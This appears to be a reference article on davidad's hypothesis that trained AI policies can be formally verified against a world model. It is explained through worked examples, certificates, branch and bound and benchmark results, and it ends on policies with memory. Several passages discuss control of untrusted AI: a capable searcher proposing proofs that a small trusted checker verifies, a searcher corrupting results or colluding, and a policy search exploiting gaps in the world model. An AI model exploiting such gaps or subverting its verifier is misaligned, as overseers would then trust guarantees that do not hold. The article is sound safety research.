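# Davidad's model-checking feasibility hypothesis: can a learned policy be formally verified against a world model?

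## What the hypothesis claims

The model-checking feasibility hypothesis is a conjecture in AI safety that a computer could prove, before anyone deploys a powerful AI system, a limit on how often the system will break a written list of safety requirements. Testing only samples a system's behaviour, whereas model checking, an established technique in computer science, uses an algorithm to work through every behaviour that a formal model allows. The conjecture is that model checking could be extended to a trained neural network acting in a model of the real world. David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, proposed it in December 2022 as one of four hypotheses in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, his plan for powerful AI. He called the text an early draft, and in March 2024 he added a note that his programme thesis for ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention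 Agency, had made it largely outdated. The original wording is still useful because a later summary leaves out most of its conditions.

### The plan around it

The Open Agency Architecture is a plan for an AI system that would hold off catastrophe while people work on longer-term answers. People and AI systems first write a *world model*, a formal description of how the environment's state changes in response to actions. They also write a *specification*, a formal statement of what must or must not happen, often with a permitted probability (davidad calls its items "desiderata"). A neural network then trains inside the world model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Training produces a *policy*, the rule that picks an action based on what the system has observed. Before deployment, an algorithm must verify the policy by proving that it meets the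 specification in the world model. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) puts a round of more familiar safety work after the proof, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and describes the deployed system as a high-level policy that trains and supervises narrow, short-lived helpers.

Three of the four hypotheses concern other parts of the plan. The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that people can feasibly build a world model that is accurate enough for the job and that they still understand. The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is that possible futures have features simple enough for people to understand, that these features can be kept within limits, and that doing so makes existential safety likely. The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis is that developers can put a time limit on what a capable policy optimises, so that it avoids locking in outcomes.

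The model-checking hypothesis is that developers could train policies for which an algorithm can prove "high-confidence bounds" relative to the world model. It also holds that AI could speed up the algorithm without being able to corrupt its answer, and that all this would be ready in time to be useful.

### From decision process to Markov chain

The standard formal model here is the Markov decision process. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, defines it by a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of actions, and a function P(s, a, s′) giving the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. Labels such as "crashed" mark the states that matter. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

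A policy chooses the actions that a decision process leaves open. If π(s) is the action that policy π picks in state s, the probability of moving from s to s′ is P(s, π(s), s′). Fixing the policy therefore turns the decision process into a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state by chance alone. This chain describes the closed loop, in which the policy and the world model run together and each action changes the state the policy responds to next.

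The tool in *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) carries out this construction for a neural network. It queries the trained network in each state the policy can reach and adds only the transitions that follow from the network's output. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool to a policy for treating sepsis. The construction is harder for policies with memory, such as those in davidad's plan, which take a history of actions and observations as input. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, that if a policy responds to the whole past, the chain's states are entire histories, of which there are infinitely many. A time limit or a finite memory makes the number of states finite, though not necessarily small.

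Once the chain exists, model checking mostly consists of solving equations. The specification is written as a formula, such as "the probability of ever reaching a crashed state is at most 0.05". Each state's probability of ending in a crash is an unknown, equal to the average of its successors' probabilities, weighted by the transition probabilities. The solution for the starting state determines whether the formula holds.

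Volk and colleagues demonstrate the method on a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. Their model has 22,469 states, and the best possible policy wins with probability 0.63. They then fixed that policy and computed its probability of picking all the cherries in time, which was 0.77, compared with 0.91 for a policy designed to pick the cherries. Verification in davidad's plan would have to do the same on a much larger scale, taking a policy trained for one purpose and computing how well it meets requirements that people wrote separately.

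All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. For most of the real world they are not, so davidad replaces the single distribution with a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. A guarantee must hold for every distribution in the set. Suilen and colleagues describe the calculation as a game in which an imaginary opponent, "nature", picks the distribution in the set that is worst for the policy. In the simplest version, each transition probability can lie anywhere in a given interval. When Volk and colleagues replaced the die's probabilities of 1/6 with intervals from 5/36 to 7/36, the best achievable chance of winning fell from 0.63 to 0.43 in the worst case and rose to 0.80 in the most favourable one. They remark that this slight uncertainty about the die matters much more than how well the player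 plays.

### A robot in a corridor

A toy case shows the whole procedure. A robot must reach the end of a corridor. At each step, a small neural network picks "fast" or "slow", and the robot then crashes, arrives or stays where it is. With "fast" it arrives with probability 0.2 and crashes with an unknown probability between 0.01 and 0.02. With "slow" it arrives with probability 0.1 and crashes with an unknown probability between 0.001 and 0.002. The specification is that the chance of ever crashing must not exceed 5%.

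Suppose the trained network picks "fast". The policy is now fixed, and only nature's choice remains. The worst choice is a crash probability of 0.02, which leaves 0.78 for staying put. Let x be the probability that the robot ever crashes. Either it crashes on this step, or it stays put and faces the same prospects again, so

x = 0.02 + 0.78x, which gives x = 0.02/0.22, or about 9.1%.

If the network picks "slow" instead, the worst case is x = 0.002/0.102, about 2.0%.

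| Network picks | Arrives, per step | Crashes, per step | Ever crashes, best case | Ever crashes, worst case | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.2 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 4.8% | 9.1% | fails |
| slow | 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.002 | 1.0% | 2.0% | passes |

The fast policy's best case is under the limit, and an engineer who had assumed a crash probability of 0.01 would have passed it. The policy fails only because the guarantee must cover the whole credal set. The verdict here is the same whether the true probability is fixed but unknown or changes from step to step, because the worst case is 0.02 at every step. Suilen and colleagues report a general result of this kind for models in which the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the uncertainty about the others.

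In the corridor, the slow robot is safer but takes about ten steps on average to finish, compared with about five for the fast one. A robot that never moved would pass with a perfect score, so a specification made up only of prohibitions is not enough. Kolly and Segerie say that most of the desiderata would be such prohibitions, with some describing what the system should achieve.

### The wording, clause by clause

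Davidad claims that it could become feasible to train policies in such a way that an algorithm can establish bounds on them. This is much weaker than claiming that an algorithm could verify any network a laboratory already has, because developers may choose the architecture and training method to suit the proof, and can train another policy if the first proves too hard to verify. The hypothesis could still be true even if today's large language models were hopeless to verify, provided that some other policy were both verifiable and good enough for the job.

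Davidad requires the algorithm to be symbolic, "infra-Bayesian" and itself formally verified. A symbolic algorithm works on compact expressions that each stand for many states. Storm can store the 44,954 transitions of the fruit game as a diagram with 946 nodes, but an adequate world model would need far greater compression. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decisions under uncertainty that no single probability distribution captures, though davidad says in a footnote that he mostly means credal sets.

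The corridor example shows why Davidad demands that the algorithm itself be verified. A common way to solve the equation is to start from x = 0 and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. For the fast policy this gives 2%, then 3.6%, then 4.8%, and eventually approaches 9.1%. A program that stopped after three rounds would report a figure below the limit and pass a policy that ought to fail, because it would have computed only the chance of a crash within three steps. Loose settings in real tools have the same effect. When Volk and colleagues relaxed Storm's precision, it computed a winning probability of 0.58 instead of 0.63. Davidad wants *sound* bounds, which the true value cannot exceed, relative to the world model. He would rely on what he calls a "verified verifier", a program whose workings people understand in detail even where they understand neither the policy nor the proof.

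AI supplies the checker with heuristics, which are educated guesses about where to look next. Under the hypothesis, these may affect only the checker's "computational cost and not its correctness". Davidad's examples are branch-and-bound algorithms and SMT solvers, which search for a solution to a set of logical constraints. Branch and bound splits a problem into pieces, computes a limit, or bound, for each and keeps splitting the ones that remain unsettled. A good guess about where to split can save an enormous amount of work, while a bad or even malicious one wastes time but doesn't make the final bound wrong. The plan can therefore use very capable AI without anyone having to trust it. Davidad adds that speeding up the calculation of bounds seems to give such systems little opportunity to collude or seek power. One way to keep the AI from affecting correctness is to have it produce a *certificate*,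 which is hard to find but easy for a small program to check.

The last clause requires verification to become feasible while there is still time for an "implementation-adequate coalition" (roughly, enough of the people who control advanced AI to carry the plan through) to adopt the plan. The change must also be a "strong Pareto improvement" for the coalition's members. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. The hypothesis could therefore be false even if there were no mathematical obstacle. This clause would fail if the method worked only ten years after everyone had deployed something else, or if it required sacrifices that the leading developers would not make.

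Kolly and Segerie state the hypothesis more briefly: it should be possible to prove bounds on the values that the AI will achieve for the desiderata, with mostly automatic checking. This keeps the central idea of a proved bound measured against a specification. It leaves out training policies with the proof in mind, the verified checker, the credal sets, the distinction between cost and correctness, and the coalition. Several of these appear elsewhere in their post, where language models guide the checking and infra-Bayesian methods supply the worst case. They address the deadline only by saying they are unsure that this kind of checking can grow beyond simple environments within a few years. A reader who saw only the short version could easily take it for a claim about neural networks in general, which is harder to defend than what davidad wrote.

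### Relative to the world model

The short version also omits the words "relative to the world-model", the most important qualification in the original. The proof covers how the network behaves as a mathematical object inside the world-model, which is itself a mathematical object. If the bound holds, it holds for the entire network, including the parts that no researcher can interpret. Davidad therefore argues that model checking could rule out capable but misaligned behaviour altogether, whether its cause is deception or a goal that training instilled by accident. He adds that this is true relative to the formal specification.

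Suppose someone mops the corridor and the slow robot's crash probability rises to 0.01 per step. Its real chance of ever crashing is then 0.01/0.11, or 9.1%. The proof of 2.0% contains no error, but it applies only to a dry corridor.

The plan's remedy is to widen the credal set to include wet floors. But if the interval for "slow" runs up to 0.01, the worst case in the proof also becomes 9.1%, and neither policy passes. A commenter under davidad's post thought much of the plan's difficulty was in making the set wide enough that a dangerous policy fails somewhere in it, but narrow enough that some useful policy passes. The commenter added that if this can work at all, a much smaller example should exist, and that davidad seemed to agree.

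Davidad says he once made the same complaint about provable safety, on the ground that "the map is not the territory", but now thinks good enough maps are plausible. He also expects that if any of the four hypotheses is false, this will become clear before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is convincing for the model-checking hypothesis, because a checker that cannot finish yields no proof, and a policy without a proof is not deployed. It is less convincing for the world model, because a proof can succeed just as easily in a wrong model as in a right one. The plan relies on human reviewers to catch such errors, helped by AI services that search the model for futures the reviewers would find surprising.

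## The case that it can be done: AI finds the proof and a small program checks it

Supporters of the hypothesis base their case on certificates. A powerful AI might take weeks to find a bound that holds, and a short program might then confirm it in seconds. People need to trust only the short program. A commenter summarising davidad's plan assigned the search to "something untrusted and quite capable".

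For the corridor robot under the slow policy, the worst-case chance x of ever crashing satisfies x = 0.002 + 0.898x. Suppose an AI proposes 2% as an upper bound. The checker substitutes 0.02 for x on the right-hand side and gets 0.01996. Because the result is no larger than 0.02, the bound is valid. (Solving the equation by repetition means starting with x = 0 and recomputing the right-hand side with each new value. The values rise toward the solution but can never exceed a number that passes this check.) The checker does one multiplication and one addition, and doesn't need to solve the equation.

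The solver that stopped after three rounds on the fast policy reported 4.8%. With that figure, the right-hand side is 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.048, or about 5.7%. This is more than 4.8%, so the checker rejects the figure.

*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes proposals of this kind as fixed-point certificates, which give a bound for every state of the model. It compares them with Farkas certificates, which come from linear programming and establish only that the probability from the starting state meets a given limit. A checker that is itself proved correct looks realistic for finite models. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) cites work by Schäffeler and Abdulaziz on formally verified solution methods for Markov decision processes.

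A checker like this still has to visit every state. If the state includes a position or a speed, there are infinitely many states, so the proof has to cover whole regions at once.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound can do this, because the limit it computes for a region holds for every input in that region. If a limit doesn't meet the requirement, it may be looser than the true one, and splitting the region tightens it. The algorithm stops when every part passes or when it finds an input that breaks the requirement.

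Suppose a network reads a position x between 0 and 10 and outputs the probability p of moving up. The requirement is that p never exceeds 0.4. The network has just two hidden units:

p(x) = 0.35 + 0.02 × max(0, x − 4) − 0.02 × max(0, x − 5)

The network's true maximum output is 0.37. Interval arithmetic, a simple bounding method, computes each unit's range separately. Over all positions, the first unit lies between 0 and 6 and the second between 0 and 5. The method combines the first unit's largest value with the second's smallest and gets an upper bound of 0.35 + 0.12 = 0.47. This bound is too high because the two units grow together, which interval arithmetic doesn't take into account. Splitting the range of positions into smaller intervals gradually accounts for this connection.

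| Positions | Computed limit on p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.47 | split |
| 0 to 5 | 0.37 | passes |
| 5 to 10 | 0.47 | split |
| 5 to 7.5 | 0.42 | split |
| 7.5 to 10 | 0.42 | split |
| each quarter of 5 to 10 | 0.395 | passes |

After nine calculations, five passing pieces cover the whole range, which proves the claim. The AI's job is to choose where to split. If it had split at 1 first, the piece from 1 to 10 would still have had a limit of 0.47, and the algorithm would have gained almost nothing. But no choice of split could have made a false claim pass. Kolly and Segerie credit branch and bound with increasing the size of network that researchers could verify from a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022, though those figures are for networks without a world model around them.

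### Supermartingale certificates

A limit on a single output says little about what happens over thousands of steps. For that, researchers use a *supermartingale certificate*, a function V that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 on every unsafe state.
- Wherever the system is still running, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its value now.

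If V meets them all, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of V at the start. To see why, imagine a huge number of runs, each of which freezes if it becomes unsafe. By the last condition, the average of V over the runs never rises above its starting value. V is at least 1 for every unsafe run and never negative for the others, so if V starts at 0.04, at most 4% of the runs can be unsafe. This bound holds after any number of steps.

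Take a walk on the whole numbers from 0 to 10 that stops safely at 0 and is unsafe at 10. In between, the policy moves it up one place with probability 0.4 and down one place with probability 0.6. An AI proposes V(x) = 1.5^(x−10). This is always positive and equals 1 at 10, so only the last condition remains. A step up multiplies V by 1.5 and a step down divides it by 1.5, so the expected value after one step is

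(0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 ÷ 1.5) × V(x) = (0.6 + 0.4) × V(x) = V(x).

V passes the check and gives a bound of 1.5^(−8), or about 3.9%, from x = 2. The exact probability is 2.2%. The bound is loose because V is still 0.017 at 0, where the danger is over. The function (1.5^x − 1)/(1.5^10 − 1) is zero at 0, passes the same check and gives 2.2%. A better search can find a tighter bound without any change to the checker.

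Suppose nobody knows the upward probability p exactly. One step multiplies the expected value of V by 1.5p + (1 − p)/1.5, or about 0.667 + 0.833p, which is at most 1 whenever p is at most 0.4. The original V therefore proves the 3.9% bound for any upward probability up to 0.4, even if the probability differs between positions or changes over time. The checker obtains this guarantee over a credal set by testing only the worst case. If p could be 0.45, the multiplier would be 1.04 and the check would rightly fail, since the true chance of reaching 10 from 2 would then be 7.7%. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) applies the idea to models whose probabilities depend on unknown parameters.

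If a neural network picks the move, the last condition becomes a claim about the network. If positions are whole numbers, the checker can run the network at the nine positions from 1 to 9 and read off p at each. If the position can be any number between 0 and 10, V still works, but the checker must prove that p stays at or below 0.4 at all of them. Branch and bound has just proved this for the two-unit network. Together, the two calculations prove that this network, acting in this world model from any starting position up to 2, ends up unsafe with probability at most 3.9%.

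### Learning the policy and the certificate together

For most systems nobody can write V down as a formula, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as V. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) does this with two programs, a learner and a verifier, that run in a loop. The learner adjusts both the policy and V to reduce violations of the conditions at a set of sample states. The verifier then lays a grid over the state space and tests the conditions at each grid point with a margin of error. The margin comes from Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change, so a pass at one grid point covers all the states around it. When a test fails, the verifier returns the state to the learner as a counterexample, and the loop repeats.

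The value of their certificate must fall by at least a fixed amount, on average, at every step until the system reaches its target. The certificate therefore proves that the system reaches the target as well as that it stays safe on the way, so a robot that never moved would fail the check.

They tested the method in a two-dimensional world of nine rooms, where an agent disturbed by noise must cross between opposite corners without touching a wall. The method failed on the task as a whole. The policy sometimes hit a wall, and the verifier ran out of time. They then divided the task into trips between rooms and proved success probabilities of 57.7% to 75.1% for the trips they could verify. The guarantees multiply when trips are chained, so the full crossing had a guarantee of only 33.0%, although the trajectories they plotted all stayed clear of the walls. The proof was sound, but the guarantee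 was too weak to justify deploying a powerful system.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) got far better bounds in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*. In the scaling that both groups use, V is at most 1 at the start, and to prove a success probability of 99.9999% it has to reach a million on the unsafe states. A function that steep needs an extremely fine grid, so they trained the logarithm of V, which only has to reach about 14. They also found a way to compute tighter Lipschitz constants.

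Their policy and certificate networks each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. On four tasks with two-dimensional states, including a pendulum and a collision-avoidance problem, the method proved that the policy would succeed with probability at least 99.9999%, in under three minutes on average. It proved the same bound on one three-dimensional task and a bound of 99.99% on another. In a preliminary test with four dimensions, it proved a bound of 99.99%, but only in five of ten runs.

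*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic machine, a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft whose state consists of airspeed, flight-path angle and rotor tilt. The policy had to take the aircraft from near-hover to forward flight despite random disturbances. The method builds branch and bound into training. It divides the state space into cells, computes the worst possible violation of the conditions in each cell, and trains both networks to bring the total down to zero. At regular intervals it splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a comfortable margin. When the total reaches zero, the proof is complete and no separate verification step is needed.

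The aircraft's policy network had 64 hidden neurons, and the certificate had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The method proved a success probability of at least 95%, using 167,411 cells and nearly 23 hours on a desktop processor. The policy succeeded every time in simulation, so the limits of the proof probably account for much of the remaining 5%.

These results support the central part of the hypothesis, that people can train a neural policy so that an algorithm proves a bound on the policy's behavior in a world model with random disturbances. They are weaker evidence that a small, trusted program can check the proof. The verifier Badings and colleagues used is a Python program running on a graphics card, whereas davidad wants a checking algorithm that is itself formally verified.

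### Training policies to be verifiable

In both these newer methods, training changes the policy as well as the certificate. That fits davidad's wording, which requires only that developers *can* train policies that an algorithm is able to verify. Developers have several ways to train such policies.

One approach is to feed counterexamples back into training, as the learner and verifier do. Davidad's planned architecture includes a similar step. A verified simulator uses branch and bound, sped up by AI, to find the worst ways the current policy could go wrong, and passes them to the reinforcement learning algorithm. He compares this to adversarial training, in which developers train a system on inputs chosen to make it fail, but here the worst cases would come with formal guarantees.

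Developers can also discourage the features that make a network hard to verify. Badings and colleagues penalised steepness when they trained their initial policies, then repeated the experiment with policies from four standard training methods without that penalty. Most combinations of task and method still reached 99.9999%, but some ran out of time, and most of those failures involved the policies with the longest initial training. A policy that has trained for longer on its task alone may therefore be harder to turn into a verifiable one, which is a small concern for the plan.

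Another approach is *shielding*. A shield is a simple program that overrides the policy whenever it chooses an action outside a permitted set. In the walk, a shield could lower any upward probability above 0.4 to 0.4. V would then prove the 3.9% bound for every possible network, because the proof would no longer depend on the network. The hard part is then designing the shield. Someone has to work out which actions are safe in which states, and a shield that blocks too many actions leaves the policy unable to do its job.

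*Distillation* trains a small network to imitate a large one. Developers verify and deploy only the small network, so the large one doesn't have to be verifiable. But the small network may lose some of the large one's skill, and the plan needs a policy capable enough to prevent catastrophe.

### A language model inside the model checker

All of this depends on good guesses about where to look next. Existing tools make their guesses with rules that people wrote by hand. The annex to Kolly and Segerie's post, much of which davidad wrote, contains a proposal to replace those rules with a language model:

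1. Add print statements to the hand-written heuristics in a tool such as Storm, PRISM or Z3, so that the program records its intermediate steps.
2. Run the tool on many problems and collect the records. The problems could come from standard reinforcement learning environments, by way of COOL-MC, or from a benchmark on which solvers compete.
3. Fine-tune a language model on these records until it imitates the heuristics.
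4. Put the language model in their place.
5. Continue training by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each problem solved that shrinks the longer the solution takes.

In the last step, the model could become better than the rules it copied. The proposal compares the reward in this step to the one for winning a game of Go. A language model is a reasonable choice because the design tolerates its main weakness, which is that it is often wrong. That would make it a poor judge of whether a policy is safe, but it can still help direct the search for a proof.

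The post's roadmap scheduled work on solver heuristics for the third quarter of 2023 and described it as suitable for internships. About two years later, one of the post's co-authors reviewed the roadmap item by item and wrote "Nope" for "Heuristics used by the solver". The co-author also gave the lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending more "safe by design" research to policymakers. Supporters still lacked a result they had expected within months, though this doesn't show that the idea fails, since nobody had run the experiment.

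### How far AI search had come by 2026

The most suggestive recent result is a theorem in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026), which shows that reinforcement learning can produce a certificate as a by-product. Many training methods already estimate a *value function*, which is the total future reward expected from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the reward is 1 for every step spent in the states that the specification requires the system to reach. If the policy reliably heads for those states, the expected value rises along the way. Subtracting the value from its maximum then gives a quantity that falls on average, as a certificate must.

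They proved that this works for both finite and continuous state spaces, provided that the policy meets the specification with probability 1 and doesn't take too long, on average, to reach the rewarded states. Finding the proof then means evaluating the policy and checking the result. If this carried over to large problems, developers could search for proofs with the same methods they use to train policies, and improvements in training would help with finding proofs, and vice versa.

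The theorem does not cover a policy that fails 1% of the time, and davidad would want a bound on how often such a policy fails. The experiments used a small grid world in which Abate and colleagues could calculate the value function by solving equations. In a large problem, a neural network would only approximate the value function, and the approximation might fail the check.

Machine-checked proofs also exist for substantial software, although people did most of the work. Kolly and Segerie mention seL4, an operating-system kernel, and CompCert, a C compiler, and suggest using parts of davidad's plan to scale up the process that produced such software, as a natural step towards the larger goal. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since they wrote that. Supporters can count this in their favour because, although more capable AI is usually harder to supervise, the plan's checker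 stays the same however capable the searcher becomes. Developers could therefore use each new system as soon as it arrived.

The commenter who summarised davidad's plan also noticed that a system able to find such a policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". A search through an enormous number of policies may well turn up one that performs well only because of a gap in the world model. A stronger searcher therefore makes proofs easier to find but also requires a more accurate world model.

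## The case that it will not scale, and the measurements so far

People who doubt the hypothesis can accept every small proof described so far. They argue that the work of verification grows much faster than the size of the problem, so a proof about three variables is little evidence that a proof about a model of the world is feasible.

### Counting states

A world model with 20 variables, each with 10 possible values, has 10^20 states. A computer that handled a billion states a second would need about 3,200 years to visit them all, and one more variable would make that 32,000 years. Computer scientists call this growth *state explosion*. The model davidad has in mind would need far more than 20 variables. Kolly and Segerie compare it to a combination of Google Earth and two video games.

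They cite COOL-MC, a tool that visits every state the policy can reach, as a small-scale version of the checking. In 2022, Gross and colleagues tested it on a grid where an agent must avoid two moving obstacles. The agent and obstacles have six coordinates between them, so the closed loop on an n by n grid has n^6 states, or a trillion when n is 100. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, the tool verified a policy on the 11 by 11 grid in about 70 minutes. It failed on the 12 by 12 grid because that grid has 69% more states.

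Kolly and Segerie also write that COOL-MC can prove properties of agents that play Atari games, but this is true only of miniature versions of the games. In the miniature James Bond game, each image has three rows of six pixels, plus one for bookkeeping. The property checked was the probability that the game ends within 15 steps, which was 0.23.

| Task | Year | States in the full model | States the policy reaches | Result |
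|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond, 3 × 6 pixels | 2022 | 172,032 | 159,744 | verified |
| Two obstacles, 11 × 11 grid | 2022 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | verified |
| Two obstacles, 12 × 12 grid | 2022 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | failed |
| Ordering blood platelets | 2026 | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | verified |
| Repairing three bridges | 2026 | 156,579 | 27,856 | verified |

The most encouraging result is from the platelet study, which Gross and colleagues published in March 2026. A policy that orders sensibly keeps the blood bank in a tiny part of the state space, so the tool never has to check the rest. But this depends on the policy being able to keep the system there. In the obstacle task, the obstacles move at random, so nearly every state is reachable whatever the policy does.

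The platelet policy had a 2.9% chance of running out of stock within 200 steps, while the best possible policy had a chance of about 3 in 10 billion. The ordinary model checker could compute that best policy because the model was small enough to solve outright. In the bridge study, Gross found a 3.5% chance that a bridge would fail within 20 years under the trained policy, while the best possible policy had no chance of failure. A doubter could fairly ask why anyone would train a neural network for problems this small. The platelet study's answer is that, as models grow, solving the whole model becomes infeasible before checking one policy does. This happened in the obstacle task, where Storm ran out of memory on the full model of the 10 by 10 grid but could check the trained policy.

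The experiments in the most recent COOL-MC paper, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), were even smaller. Language models wrote the weights of policy networks directly, without training. The largest model had 16,496 states, and the largest networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Exact checking proved useful in one run, where a language model's edit to a taxi-driving network raised the share of states in which it chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but cut the probability of meeting a fuel-safety requirement from 1 to 0. The model checker caught this failure, and a further edit repaired it.

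None of these 2026 models is larger than the obstacle grid of 2022. The later papers were meant to show new uses for the tool, not to test the largest possible model, so they don't establish a maximum size, but they don't show any growth in size either.

Network size matters much less here, because the tool only has to run the network. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) even verified open-source language models as policies, with a fixed random seed, in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. They used standard grid worlds, which have few states.

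### Proofs that do not list states

Supporters reply that a proof doesn't have to list every state. If the 20 variables didn't affect each other, a checker could treat them separately and consider 200 cases instead of 10^20. A certificate also covers a whole region of states at once.

Both points are right, but the growth returns when a neural policy reads all 20 variables, because each variable can then influence the action and, through it, all the others. Certificates also scale poorly with the number of variables. Kong and colleagues needed 167,411 cells for the three variables of their tilt-rotor aircraft, or about 55 divisions per variable. At the same fineness, six variables would need 28 billion cells. Their method keeps cells large where the proof is easy, so the true figure might be far lower. But Badings and colleagues, using a different method, already found four variables difficult.

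Another option is to sample runs of the system instead of exploring its states. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that this easily handles models with billions of states, though the guarantee is only statistical.

### From a hundred neurons to a million

The best-known evidence of progress concerns verifying the network on its own. Kolly and Segerie give figures of a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but they link to the details without naming the networks or the properties verified, so the figures are best read as a rough trend.

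*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) documents the change in technique behind that trend. Early solvers, such as one that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, turn the network and the property into logical constraints and search for an input that violates the property. Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN replace the network's nonlinear parts with linear bounds, which are quick to compute, and use branch and bound where those bounds are too loose. In the survey's comparison, many tools perform about equally well on an old aircraft benchmark, but on other control tasks the newer tools pull ahead as the number of properties grows.

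An annual contest, VNN-COMP, compares tools for verifying neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The teams used standard file formats and hardware of equal cost, and had to finalize their tools' settings before they saw the final tests. The contest therefore gives the field a good way to measure progress in neural network verification.

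VNN-COMP, however, tests what Marzari and colleagues call *step-wise* verification, which checks whether the network could choose an unsafe action in a given situation. Davidad's hypothesis requires *multi-step* verification, which checks whether the network and its environment could reach an unsafe state over time. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. A step-wise proof can establish that the robot never picks "forward" there, even if its sensors are slightly off, but not that it never hits anything, because a series of individually reasonable moves may lead it somewhere with no safe move left.

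### Fifty decisions in a row

A second contest, ARCH-COMP, has a category for closed loops with neural controllers. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a review of the wider field, makes the same distinction between the two contests and lists scalability among the current challenges. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools competed on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before.

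The controllers have far fewer than a million neurons. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car that must keep a safe distance when the car in front brakes. The proof has to cover five seconds, with a decision every tenth of a second. In another, a network with 500 hidden neurons steers a simple vehicle to a target within ten seconds, and the proof has to cover only starting positions in a square 0.05 units wide. These benchmarks also require a yes-or-no answer, whereas davidad wants a probability.

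The horizons are short because overestimates compound. After the first decision, the verifier computes a box that contains every state the car could be in, along with some it can't reach. The next calculation starts from the whole box, so it includes those unreachable states and adds more. If each step makes the box 20% too wide, then after 50 steps it is 1.2^50, or about 9,100, times too wide. A box that should be one centimetre wide is then 91 metres wide, and the verifier can no longer rule out a crash even if none is possible.

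Tighter bounds help a lot. If each step made the box only 5% too wide, the final box would be only 11 times too wide. The verifier can also split the starting region and follow each piece separately, but Marzari and colleagues report that the need for splitting limits how far such methods scale.

Supporters have a good answer to this argument. A supermartingale certificate requires checking only one step from each state, so the looseness does not build up. The check also covers only a single pass through the policy, the world model and the certificate, which is close to what the VNN-COMP tools do well. Progress on large networks is therefore more relevant than the distinction between the two kinds of verification suggests.

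Verifying step-wise properties still falls short of what the hypothesis needs. Such a property typically covers a small neighbourhood around one input, such as a sensor reading with a little noise, whereas the condition on a certificate must hold throughout the region where the system might operate. Someone also has to find the certificate, and if it is a second neural network, it needs verifying too. Marzari and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

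### No short proof for every network

Some doubters argue from complexity theory that the difficulty is permanent. Most of the networks in these contests consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If it were known which units were on (passing on their input) and which were off, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and finding a bad input would be easy. But a network with only 64 such units has 2^64 possible on-off patterns, or about 18 billion billion. Most of them can't occur in the network, but the verifier has to determine which.

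Deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network break a requirement is NP-complete. Running the network on such an input quickly confirms the violation, but finding one may be as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to confirm, and no known method is fast in every case.

The opposite claim, that no bad input exists, matters more for davidad's plan. If every safe network had a short proof of its safety that a small program could check, then the problem classes NP and coNP would be identical, which complexity theorists widely expect to be false. If they are right, some safe networks have no short proof for an AI to find, however capable it is.

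A network could behave well on every input except a secret one, which it detects by applying a cryptographic function to each input and comparing the result with a stored value. To prove a network of this kind safe, a verifier would have to show that no input produces the stored value, and a good cryptographic function is designed so that there is no better way to do this than trying every input.

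This rules out an algorithm that efficiently verifies any network, but davidad's hypothesis only requires verifying policies that developers have trained to be verifiable. The search for a proof about the network with the secret input would fail, so nobody would deploy that network. Engineers also routinely solve large NP-complete problems when the instances have helpful structure, and training can supply that structure.

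The remaining question is whether a policy with a short proof can also be capable enough for its task. Complexity theory doesn't settle this, and the failures among Badings and colleagues' longest-trained policies are mildly discouraging.

### Policies with memory

COOL-MC has verified only memoryless policies, which respond only to the present state, whereas davidad's plan calls for policies with memory. A policy with memory is often a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers called its *hidden state* from one step to the next as a summary of the past.

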